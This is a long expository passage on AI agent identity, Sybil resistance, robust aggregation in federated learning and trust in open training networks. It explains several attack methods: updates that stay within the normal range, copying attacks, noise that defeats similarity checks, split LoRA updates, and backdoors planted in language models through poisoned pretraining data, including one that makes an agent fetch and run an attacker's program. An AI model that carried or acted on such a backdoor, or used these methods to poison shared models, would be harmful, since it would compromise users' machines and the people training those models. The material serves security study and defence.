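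Agents that work for the same company often don't check one another's identity either. In many pipelines, where each agent passes its output to the next, the software identifies an agent only by its position in the sequence. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines 147 records of benchmark tasks run without an attacker. In 77 of them, some steps had no check on who was answering, for instance when an agent repeated a failed call. These gaps were more common in single-agent coding tasks (84 per cent) than in two-agent tasks (44 per cent), so many of them concern tools rather than other agents.

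Bappy and colleagues built a pipeline of ten agents and replaced up to two of its three parallel workers with impostors. The other agents accepted the impostors' output and passed it on in 76 to 78 per cent of tests, with little difference between the three language models they tried. They call this a Sybil attack, but it is impersonation, and giving each agent its own key would stop an outsider from taking an agent's place.

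### Handing authority to another agent

Ben, the sole trader, might sign a credential that lets his agent spend up to $100 on tools by Friday. The agent can pass on some of this authority by signing a second credential that lets a helper spend $20. The helper shows both credentials to a seller, who checks that each signature is valid, that the agent named in the first credential signed the second, and that the second allows nothing that the first doesn't.

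These checks don't protect Ben's total budget. His agent could authorize ten helpers to spend $20 each, and if each went to a different seller, all ten sellers would see a valid chain and the helpers would together spend $200. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total that every seller can check before accepting a payment.

Withdrawing authority takes time too. In an example by Ramil and colleagues, Alice allows an agent to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. If she revokes this permission, a trade may still go through before the blockchain has finalised the revocation. Trades above $10,000 therefore have to wait for Δ blocks. If finalising takes λ blocks, Alice's revocation arrives in time if she sends it less than

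Δ − λ

blocks after the agent submits the trade. With Δ = 64, λ = 20 and a new block every 12 seconds, she has just under nine minutes. A compromised agent could avoid the wait by splitting a $50,000 trade into five trades of $10,000, unless the permission also limits the total.

### Which program is running?

A seller can replace an agent's model while keeping the agent's key, so a buyer needs separate evidence about the program. Hardware attestation relies on a chip with a secret signing key from its manufacturer. The chip loads the program into protected memory and hashes it. The buyer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash so that the seller can't reuse an old answer. The buyer checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip, then compares the hash with one that a trusted reviewer has published. But the seller may have the machine in its own building, and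 if it extracts the chip's key, it can attest to programs that never ran.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on a mathematical proof instead of a chip manufacturer. Its design, BAID, uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that the result came from that exact program. If Ben's agent used BAID, the steps would be as follows.

1. Ben passes an identity check. A smart contract records his user ID and public key, but not his name.
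2. His computer hashes the agent's program and its settings, which include a template of his face. It combines the hashes with his user ID and a name to form the agent's ID, and registers this in another contract that points back to his.
3. Ben passes a face check and signs a credential with the agent's task, permissions and expiry date.
4. The agent proves to a seller that the face check succeeded, that its settings match the public record, and that it ran the registered program at every step. It also proves which servers supplied any outside data.
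5. The seller checks the proof and the credential, including whether Ben has revoked it.

Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so the agent can't skip or reorder steps. On an Apple M1 chip, each step took 9 to 19 milliseconds to run but 15 to 40 seconds to prove. Checking a proof took at most 93 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues state in an appendix that the proof stays the same size however long the job is, but in their measurements each step added about 250 kilobytes. At that rate, a job with 100 exchanges would need more than an hour of computing and a proof of about 25 megabytes, which would be hard to justify for a five-cent invoice.

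The proof covers the program on Ben's computer, but that program may send its questions to a language model elsewhere. BAID can prove that an answer came from OpenAI's server, for example, but not which model produced it. For the face check, the proof compares two sets of measurements without showing that either came from a camera, so anyone who copied the template from the settings file could apparently submit it as a new scan.

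Ramil and colleagues try to detect a changed model from the agent's behaviour. Their ABCD framework combines an algorithmic fingerprint, such as a hash of the model, with a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic identity and a record of delegation. Buyers can't check the hash because the owner keeps the model secret, but they can check response times, among other things. In one example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and an alarm goes off when a response time differs from normal by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers the alarm, but 230 does not.

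Ramil and colleagues prove that this method detects any swap that pushes a monitored measure past its limit, and acknowledge that it misses other swaps. If the measure is speed, the method could miss a poisoned invoice tool that changes one bank account number in 1,000 but runs as fast as before, and it might flag an honest supplier that upgraded its servers.

A more radical solution is to calculate the model from the key. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain. The agent's model weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, all follow from its private key, and the blockchain rejects any step by a model with different weights. But this agent has only 416 weights, which never change. A language model gets its weights from training, so this method can't produce one.

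None of these methods shows that a program is safe. If a seller poisons a tool before registering it, the tool will pass every check.

### Do these designs stop Sybils?

BAID's protection against Sybils depends entirely on checking the owner's identity. The proofs about programs don't help, because an attacker could register the same program 500 times under different names and prove that every copy is genuine. Lin and colleagues argue that the identity check gives each identity a real-world cost, but they don't limit how many agents each owner can have, so after one check each further agent costs only a transaction fee.

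BAID publishes a link from each agent to its owner's contract, so a marketplace could give one owner's 500 agents a single vote between them. This works only if each principal is limited to one user ID, and Lin and colleagues don't explain how to enforce that limit. The user ID in their example belongs to the sales division of a laptop retailer, which suggests that a company could register each division separately.

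ABCD offers less protection. Its theorem on "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" proves only that an attacker can't pass for a registered agent without that agent's key. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on blockchain fees to prevent mass registration. They describe the fees as prohibitive for spammers, yet their threat model assumes that attackers can register valid identities at negligible cost. The bulk registrations on ERC-8004 support that assumption. ABCD also links every agent to an owner, but the owner can be a pseudonym, so an attacker can invent 500 owners as easily as 500 agents.

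### Which record should follow a changed agent?

Suppose Ben's own invoice tool has completed 100 jobs. He might then start nine copies, sell the tool or give it a new model. A single score attached to its key could stay the same after any of these changes, even when it no longer describes what the buyer will get. It would be better to keep one record of the principal's conduct, such as refunds and broken promises, and another of the quality of each program version's work.

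| Change | Principal's record | Program's record |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | All copies share it, along with one vote and one spending limit | All copies share it while they run the same version |
| Sale | Stays with the seller, and the new owner brings its own | Goes with the program if there is proof that it hasn't changed |
| Retraining or a new model | Continues | Starts again, with the old record as weak evidence |

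If the principal's record continues, an owner can't escape a bad reputation by releasing an update. The old program's record can still count for something too. Xia and Wang's formula for borrowing evidence from related skills would work here, with the old version in place of the related skill. If the old version averaged 0.98 over 100 jobs and the new one averages 0.6 over five, a factor of 0.1 gives

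(5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 100 × 0.98) / (5 + 0.1 × 100) ≈ 0.85.

After 50 jobs at the same standard, the estimate would fall to 0.66. A seller can still earn a good record with an expensive model and then exploit it with a cheap one. A lower factor would shorten the period in which this is profitable.

Existing designs differ in how they handle an agent being sold, updated or copied. An ERC-8004 registration keeps its reviews when the owner sells it, whatever the new owner does with the agent. In BAID, an agent's ID depends on its program, settings and owner, so even a bug fix produces a new ID, though the contract keeps a history of versions. In Suzuki's design, each key has one public history. If two copies of an agent try to add the next entry, only one can succeed, but both can still do other work under the same key. A seller can keep a copy of any key it hands over, so the new owner should create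 a new key, and both parties should sign a statement linking it to the old one.

### Standards and gatekeepers

Many of the technical parts are already standardised. The World Wide Web Consortium completed its DID standard in 2022 and version 2.0 of verifiable credentials in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the signature format behind Web Bot Auth in 2024 and set up a working group in 2025 to standardise Web Bot Auth itself.

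Rules for delegation between agents are less settled. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, concluded in an October 2025 white paper that existing standards work fairly well for agents inside one organisation but leave gaps when agents deal with other organisations or pass their authority on. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It also proposed a project to try out existing identity standards on companies' agents. These efforts mainly concern who an agent is and what it may do, so a marketplace that wants to count principals will need something more.

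Anyone with a web domain can publish keys for Web Bot Auth, but each site decides which domains to let in. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports measurements by HUMAN Security showing that Meta and OpenAI sent 89 per cent of agent requests in October 2026. A typical site that accepted only these two companies would lose about a ninth of its agent traffic, so it has little reason to assess anybody else. A new agent could then be refused for lacking a record that it can build only by being let in.

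Identifying operators still has benefits. A buyer who loses $20,000 to a poisoned tool can sue, and a marketplace can stop a dishonest seller from returning under a new key. Ramil and colleagues point out that a record of ownership alone isn't enough for this, because nobody can make a pseudonymous owner pay more than it has locked up in advance. With BAID, a cheated buyer would have to ask the identity checker for the owner's name. The same checker could, by mistake or under pressure, shut an honest trader out of every marketplace that relied on it.

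A marketplace can reduce that power by asking for identification only when it matters. Pogorelec reports that in 85 per cent of the 281,627 visits Cequence sampled, agents only read pages or compared products. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for actions such as payments and changes of payee. Unknown agents could then browse freely. Sellers could choose among several identity checkers, since a buyer who wants to sue needs only one genuine name. For votes, the marketplace would need a single checker or several that compare their lists, as with personhood credentials.

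## Can robust averaging keep poisoned updates out of a shared model?

A seller can have valid credentials and good intentions and still offer a tool trained on poisoned data. Suppose the marketplace's sellers train a model for reading invoices together, because none has enough invoices to train a good one alone. The invoices are confidential, so the sellers use federated learning, in which participants share changes to a model but not their data. Training repeats three steps, often thousands of times.

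1. A server sends the current model to every participant.
2. Each participant calculates an update, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would make it more accurate on that participant's own invoices.
3. The server averages the updates and changes the model accordingly.

The server never receives the invoices, so it can't compare an update with the data behind it. A single participant can also move the average by any amount, as one extreme review could on ERC-8004. Statisticians measure this weakness by a rule's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push its result to any value. The mean of *n* inputs has a breakdown point of 1/*n*, which is close to zero in a large network.

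Robust aggregation replaces the mean of the submitted updates with a rule that limits how far a corrupted minority can move the result. It works well against crude attacks by a few identities, but it cannot work once an attacker controls half of all identities. It was also not designed to stop a small amount of poisoning that changes the model's behaviour only in rare situations.

### The same eight updates under different rules

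Suppose seven honest sellers want to increase one parameter by 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and an attacker sends −20. The average of the honest updates is 1, but the average of all eight is about −1.6, so the parameter decreases even though every honest seller wanted to increase it.

The *median* is the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values if *n* is even. Here it is 0.95. For a whole model, the server takes the median of each parameter separately.

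The *trimmed mean* needs a number *f*, the most bad updates that the server expects. It sorts the values for each parameter, drops the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, and averages the rest:

(*x*<sub>(*f*+1)</sub> + … + *x*<sub>(*n*−*f*)</sub>) / (*n* − 2*f*).

With *f* = 1, it drops −20 and 1.3 and also gives 0.95.

*Krum*, which dates from 2017, chooses one of the submitted updates. It gives each update a score,

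*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ ‖*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>‖²,

where the sum runs over the *n* − *f* updates closest to *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, including *x*<sub>*i*</sub> itself, and picks the update with the lowest score. (This is the version in Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*; the original leaves out one more distant neighbour.) The update of 1.0 has a score of 0.28 and the attacker's has a score of about 2,634, so Krum returns 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several updates with low scores. If it averages the best seven, it drops the attacker and returns the honest average exactly.

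All these rules require *f* to be less than *n*/2. Suppose the attacker registers seven more identities and sends −20 from each, so eight of the 15 updates are bad. For the rules that need *f*, the server sets it to 7, the highest value allowed.

| Rule | One attacker identity | Eight attacker identities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.6 | −10.2 |
| Median | 0.95 | −20 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | −20 |
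| Krum | 1.0 | −20 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | −20 |

The robust rules now do worse than the plain mean, because they treat the seven honest sellers as the outliers. The median drops abruptly from 0.7, the lowest honest value, with six bad identities to −9.65 with seven.

If 50 identities send 0 and the other 50 send 1, the server can't tell which group is honest, whatever rule it uses. Because *f* counts identities, a network that knows how many attackers it has still needs to limit how many identities each one can hold.

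### Honest sellers who look like attackers

Even a small minority of attackers causes some error that no rule can avoid, because honest participants' data, and hence their updates, differ. The degree of difference is called heterogeneity. Suppose 90 of 100 identities send 0 and ten send 1. If the ten are attackers, the honest sellers all agree on 0, so a good rule should return exactly 0. But the ten could instead be honest sellers with Japanese customers, while ten of the 90 zeros come from an attacker who wants the model to stay bad at Japanese invoices. The honest average is then 10/90, or about 0.11. The server receives the same 100 numbers in both cases, so a rule that correctly returns 0 in the first case will also return 0 in the second, where the honest average is 0.11.

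Allouah and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Let *f* identities send 1 and *n* − *f* send 0. In the second case, the honest average is *f*/(*n* − *f*) and the variance of the honest updates is *f*(*n* − 2*f*)/(*n* − *f*)². A rule that returns 0 has a squared error of *f*²/(*n* − *f*)². Dividing this by the variance gives

*f* / (*n* − 2*f*).

No rule can guarantee a squared error below this multiple of the honest updates' variance. With 100 identities, the multiple is 0.125 if 10 are bad, so the result can be off by about 0.35 standard deviations of the honest updates. If 40 are bad, the multiple is 2 and the result can be off by about 1.4 standard deviations.

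*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that the trained model has an unavoidable error proportional to the share of attackers times the variance among honest participants' updates, however many updates the server collects. The paper's explanation is that a strange update may come from an attacker or from somebody with rare and valuable data.

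These results assume that the honest variance has a fixed upper limit throughout training. That is often unrealistic, because honest participants tend to disagree more while the model is still far from a good solution. Even fitting a straight line to data can break the assumption. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the variance grow with the size of the average honest update, up to

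*G*² + *B*² × (size of the average honest update)².

They proved that training then breaks down once the share of attackers reaches

1 / (2 + *B*²),

at which point the error can be arbitrarily large. If *B* = 0, this is the familiar half. If *B*² = 2, it is a quarter, and if *B*² = 8, a tenth. A network whose members do very different kinds of work may therefore fail long before attackers have a majority, and the server can't measure *B* reliably because it doesn't know which updates are honest.

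Heterogeneity does less harm if one model can fit every honest participant's data at once, as a very large model may be able to. Honest updates then shrink towards zero during training, so an attacker who keeps sending large updates stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that under this condition a robust rule can reach the true solution, provided that attackers are few enough relative to *B*². The condition would fail if two honest sellers labelled the same invoice differently, for instance because they follow different accounting rules.

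### What the rules guarantee in 2026

Researchers are still improving the theory behind Krum and the median, though both methods are old. Engineers have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum because it performs better in practice, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They also tightened the guarantee for Krum and showed that some earlier analyses that other researchers had called tight were loose.

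The table applies the formulas from *Fixing by Mixing* and from Bareilles and colleagues to a network of 100 identities. Each number is the tightest upper bound from either paper on the rule's squared error, as a multiple of the honest variance.

| Rule | 10 bad identities | 40 bad identities |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 0.125 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 36 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.6 | 17.3 |
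| Median | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 17.5 |

The true worst cases may be smaller than these guarantees. For Krum with ten bad identities, Bareilles and colleagues prove only that the worst case lies between about 1.2 and 6.6. The trimmed mean has the best guarantee when there are few bad identities, but with 40 of them, none of the rules has a very useful guarantee.

The guarantees also compare the result with the honest average, which may not be what every honest seller needs. In a simple example from Karimireddy and colleagues, about half of the participants hold +1, the rest hold −1, and nobody is attacking. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1, ignoring almost half of the network. The same problem appeared when the researchers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits on 20 machines, each holding different data, with some digits much rarer than others.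 Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, against 89.9 per cent for Krum and 80.4 per cent for the median, which largely failed to learn the rarer digits. Even without an attacker, a robust rule may therefore make a marketplace's model worse for sellers with unusual customers.

### Attacks that stay within the normal range

An attacker who sends −20 is easy to outvote. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg presented a subtler attack in 2019 under the title "A Little Is Enough". The attacker estimates the average *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of the honest updates and sends

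*μ* − *zσ*

from every identity, where *z* is small. For the seven honest sellers, *μ* is 1 and *σ* is 0.2. With *z* = 1.5, three attackers all send 0.7, which is exactly what one of the honest sellers sent. The median and the trimmed mean both fall from 1 to 0.85. No single round looks suspicious, but the error has the same direction every time, and over many rounds it can ruin the model. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, attacks of this type broke most earlier defences.

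They also devised a "mimic" attack, which uses no false data. Every attacker copies the update of one honest participant, which gives that participant's data far too much influence. Nobody can reject the copies for their content, because the original is honest. An operator with many identities can do this with almost no work. With five attackers among 25 machines, each of which held different digits, Krum's accuracy fell to 37 per cent and the median's to 64 per cent. Plain averaging still reached 93 per cent, because five extra copies of an honest update shift an average only slightly.

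Karimireddy and colleagues recommend two countermeasures. The first is momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its own recent updates:

*m*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *β*)*g* + *βm*<sub>old</sub>,

where *g* is the latest update. With *β* = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten updates. Random noise in the honest updates largely cancels out, which leaves less room for an attacker to hide. Momentum can't remove lasting differences between participants' data, though.

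Bucketing reduces those differences. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimic attack rose from 37 to 53 per cent for Krum and from 64 to 79 per cent for the median. But bucketing can also turn a minority of bad identities into a majority of bad groups, because one attacker corrupts the average of its whole group. If 30 of 100 identities are bad, an average of 51 per cent of the pairs will contain at least one.

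In centred clipping, the server starts from a guess, such as the previous result, and limits how far each update can pull the result away from that guess. In the digit tests, this reached 91.5 per cent under the mimic attack without any bucketing. It also slows attackers who hold a majority. If the server starts at 1 and limits each pull to 0.5, the eight identities that send −20 move the result only to 0.73 in the first round. But if the honest updates stay near 1, the attackers drag the result to about −20 after several hundred rounds. The server also has to choose the limit, and a good choice depends on how much honest updates vary.

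### Mixing each update with its neighbours

Allouah and colleagues developed nearest-neighbour mixing in *Fixing by Mixing* as an alternative to bucketing's random groups. The server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with one attacker, all seven honest updates become 1.0, while the attacker's −20 becomes about −2. The median of the mixed updates is 1.0 instead of 0.95.

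They tested this on handwritten digits with 17 machines. An attacker controlled four of them, and the data differed greatly between the honest machines. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98 per cent accuracy. The table gives the accuracy under whichever of five attacks did the most damage. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
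|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Krum alone did no better than guessing among ten digits. Mixing helped every rule a great deal, but even the best combination lost 19 points when an attacker controlled less than a quarter of the machines. An attack designed against mixing might do more damage than these five.

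The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. If a rule has a guaranteed multiple of *κ*, mixing changes it to at most

8*f*(*κ* + 1) / (*n* − *f*).

With one bad identity in 100, this improves the guarantee for the paper's version of Krum from about 6.1 to 0.57. With ten, the guarantee doesn't improve, going from 6.75 to 6.9. The large gains in the tests came at an even higher share of attackers, so they are evidence that it helps against attacks people have tried, but they don't prove that it would help against others.

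### Looking for updates that are too similar

FoolsGold, which Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh introduced in 2018, was an early attempt to deal directly with Sybils in federated learning. Unlike the other rules, which limit the influence of unusual updates, it limits the influence of updates that are too much alike. It assumes that identities working for one attacker all push the model towards the same goal, while honest participants with different data push in different directions. The server adds up each identity's updates over all rounds, measures the angles between these totals, and gives little weight to identities whose totals point in nearly the same direction. This doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are, and it can work even if they are in the majority.

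An attacker can defeat the test by adding noise that cancels out. Suppose it wants eight identities to contribute a poisoned update *p* on average. Each one sends *p* + *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, where the eight noise vectors add up to zero and are at right angles to *p*. The cosine of the angle between two of these updates is

(‖*p*‖² + *e*<sub>*i*</sub> · *e*<sub>*j*</sub>) / (‖*p*‖² + ‖*e*‖²).

If the noise is evenly spread, with ‖*e*‖² = 7‖*p*‖², then *e*<sub>*i*</sub> · *e*<sub>*j*</sub> = −‖*p*‖² and the cosine between any two updates is zero. The eight updates look unrelated, although their average is *p*. Each is about 2.8 times as long as *p*, so a limit on length would force the attacker to poison the model more slowly. If every identity repeats its own noise in each round, adding up past updates doesn't expose the pattern either. To counter cancelling noise, FoolsGold's designers concentrated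 the comparison on the parameters that matter most to the model's output, but an attacker can add cancelling noise to those as well.

The designers also acknowledged that FoolsGold doesn't stop a lone attacker, who has no accomplices sending similar updates. It can penalise honest participants too, such as two bookkeepers whose updates are similar because their customers are. In a mimic attack, where attackers copy an honest participant's updates, FoolsGold would penalise that participant along with the copies.

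### How many attackers are realistic?

Most research on these attacks assumed that between 20 and 50 per cent of participants were malicious. In 2022, Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that this was too high for a real system with millions of phones. An attacker who only tampered with the phones' data would be unlikely to control more than 0.1 per cent of participants, or 0.01 per cent if it had to take over the devices and alter their updates. At those levels, they found that simple defences that needed little computation kept the model's overall accuracy almost unharmed.

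This argument is reasonable for a phone maker, because the attacker would have to break into real phones one at a time. It doesn't apply to an open network with free keys, where an attacker facing 10,000 honest agents needs only 1,112 identities to make up 10 per cent of the total. A network could justify the lower figures only if something else, such as deposits or proof of personhood, kept fake identities scarce.

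Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied attacks that aim to make a model worse at everything. An attacker may prefer a model that works normally except when its input contains a particular supplier's name. That kind of attack requires much less poisoning.

### Updates to language models come in pieces

Fully retraining a language model is too expensive for most participants, so they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each participant trains two small tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, whose product *AB* gives the change to the model. This greatly reduces the data that participants have to send. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, found that LoRA also allows a new attack, because in some systems participants submit *A* and *B* separately and nobody checks the product.

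In a simplified example with single numbers, some honest participants send *A* = 2 and *B* = 3, and others send *A* = −2 and *B* = −3, so the product is 6 in both cases. An attacker who sends *A* = 2 and *B* = −3 gets a product of −6, but a median or outlier test accepts both numbers because each is common among honest participants. Dong and colleagues built such an attack for full-sized tables and tested it on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2. It needed no access to the training data and no cooperation between participants, and standard anomaly detectors didn't detect it.

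A server could multiply the tables and apply its robust rule to the products, though it would have to handle much more data. That would close this gap, but the attacker could still send tables whose products stay within the range of honest ones.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

Robust aggregation protects a model from bad updates by limiting their share of the total, but that share hardly matters for one attack, which implants a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to implant one at every model size tested.

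The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, varying the size, the amount of data and the number of poisoned documents. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

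The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and another made a model comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes how it responds. In the fine-tuning test, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

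Anthropic limits the conclusion to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The main experiment didn't include the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model was also small by 2026 standards.

### Why a small share is no longer reassuring

Suppose a marketplace promises that attackers supply at most 1 per cent of the documents in its shared training set. In a set of 10,000 documents, that allows 100 poisoned ones, which weren't enough in the main experiment. In a set of a million, it allows 10,000, or 40 times as many as the attack needed. If the number needed stays constant, the same promise offers less protection as the network grows.

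This doesn't contradict the theorems about robust aggregation, which limit a different kind of error. With 250 bad identities among a million, the unavoidable squared error is only 0.00025 times the honest variance. An error that small in the average update may not matter for ordinary invoices, but the update could still contain a change that matters only when a trigger appears. Souly and colleagues pooled all the documents in one place and didn't use a robust rule, so their experiments don't show whether a median would have removed the backdoor. A median might remove it if only a few participants' updates contained the pattern, but it would then tend to remove rare honest knowledge too, such as how to read invoices from a country with only a few sellers.

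An honest participant can also submit poisoned updates. If a seller trains on public web pages, an attacker can publish 250 poisoned documents on the web without joining the network. Identity checks wouldn't help, because the seller is honest. If the attacker reached many honest sellers, the poisoned updates wouldn't look like a minority that robust averaging could exclude.

To prevent this kind of attack, a network would have to limit the number of poisoned contributions, whatever its size. Some Sybil defences do limit the number of fake identities. SybilLimit, for example, admits about ten per attack edge. Its designers wanted to keep fakes in the minority, and by that standard 25 attack edges in a network of a million are harmless. But those edges would admit about 250 fakes, enough for this attack if each contributed one document. If the network doesn't limit contributions per identity,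 one attack edge is enough.

### From gibberish to running commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that makes an agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it on the user's computer. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again. This is more serious than a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is mainly a nuisance.

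They trained three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model to operate a computer by typing commands, but the backdoor survived. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on the target company's computers, so the attacker would not need to plant anything there.

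| Model size (parameters) | Success with the file-path trigger | Success with a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a working agent will meet the trigger many times. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability, so a buyer who tested such an agent in the usual way would find nothing wrong.

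The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a note to other programmers, that described the trigger and the command as if they were a normal procedure. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent generally worked less well. Filters that look for a suspicious format are less likely to catch the prose, because it has no fixed format.

The poison rate and the number of poisoned tokens were both much higher than in the 2025 experiments. At 0.1 per cent, the poison came to about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000. The attack still had some success on the largest model at 0.0005 per cent, which is about 500,000 tokens. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so we can't tell from these results whether the amount of poison needed stays constant as the training data grows. The backdoor did survive realistic further training,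 which resolves one of the doubts about the earlier work. The results also suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, at least up to 4 billion parameters.

The share of poison still matters if the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed an approximate power law,

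Δ ≈ *Cε*<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2<sup>*a*</sup>. A fixed number of bad documents therefore does less and less general damage as the clean data grows, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

Halder and colleagues explain the power law with a simplified model in which much of the useful information comes from rare, extreme examples. A strict cutoff for extreme values removes poison but also discards some of that information, while a looser cutoff keeps more of both. The same tradeoff applies to how much the median and the trimmed mean ignore the sellers with Japanese customers.

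## How do open training networks check the work of strangers?

The server in the invoice example can't check an update because it never sees the invoices behind it. Networks that train language models on public web text avoid this problem because a checker can download the same text and test an update on it, or repeat part of the work and compare the results. If work has to pass a check before it counts, someone running a hundred idle identities earns no more than someone running one. The network then depends on how good its checks are and on who runs them.

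### From approved partners to strangers

The first large training runs over the internet vetted participants before letting them join. Prime Intellect, a company that pools computing power, trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 groups of machines from approved contributors. Nous Research's network, Psyche, also allowed only approved participants to help train its Consilience model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that was open to strangers and compares the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

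| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Who could contribute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved partners | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Psyche) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved partners | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta only | 65.6% |

Random guessing scores about 25 per cent, so Consilience had learned little of what this test measures. Covenant-72B did slightly better than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Strangers can evidently train a competent model together, but it is several years behind the best models. In October 2026, *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a report by Vance-Law and Bligen for the Decentralization Research Center, found that frontier-scale training was still concentrated.

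Taking part in Covenant-72B required at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which rules out most people. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 peer IDs took part in total. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can change hands. But one operator can hold several IDs, so the true number could be lower.

### Does an update improve the model?

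Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which several of its developers had introduced a year earlier at the company Templar AI. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gauntlet works. The system runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own currency, TAO. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it.

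Let *L*(*θ*, *D*) be the error that a model with parameters *θ* makes in predicting a sample of text *D*. The validator applies a small fraction *β* of a peer's update Δ to the model and measures how far the error falls:

score = *L*(*θ*, *D*) − *L*(*θ* − *β*Δ, *D*).

These scores vary a lot from round to round, so Gauntlet uses them only to rank the peers it has just tested, and keeps a running rating for each peer, much as chess federations do. In the first live run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters, validators could test five peers per round. The 15 peers with the best overall scores contributed to the model with equal weight.

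Updates are public, so a peer could copy somebody else's. Gauntlet assigns each peer its own slice of text, and the validator checks whether the peer's update improves the model more on that slice than on random text. An honest peer usually passes, while a copier passes only about half the time. Gauntlet multiplies each peer's rating by a running average of these results (+1 for a pass, −1 for a failure), so a copier's score drifts towards zero. The same test catches an operator who registers several times and submits one update under every name.

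An operator with plenty of hardware can still choose between one strong peer and several weaker ones that do real work. To discourage splitting, Gauntlet squares the scores before it shares out rewards. Suppose one strong peer would score *S* above the lowest peer, and each of *k* weaker ones would score *s*. Splitting pays if *ks*² > *S*², or

*s* > *S* / √*k*.

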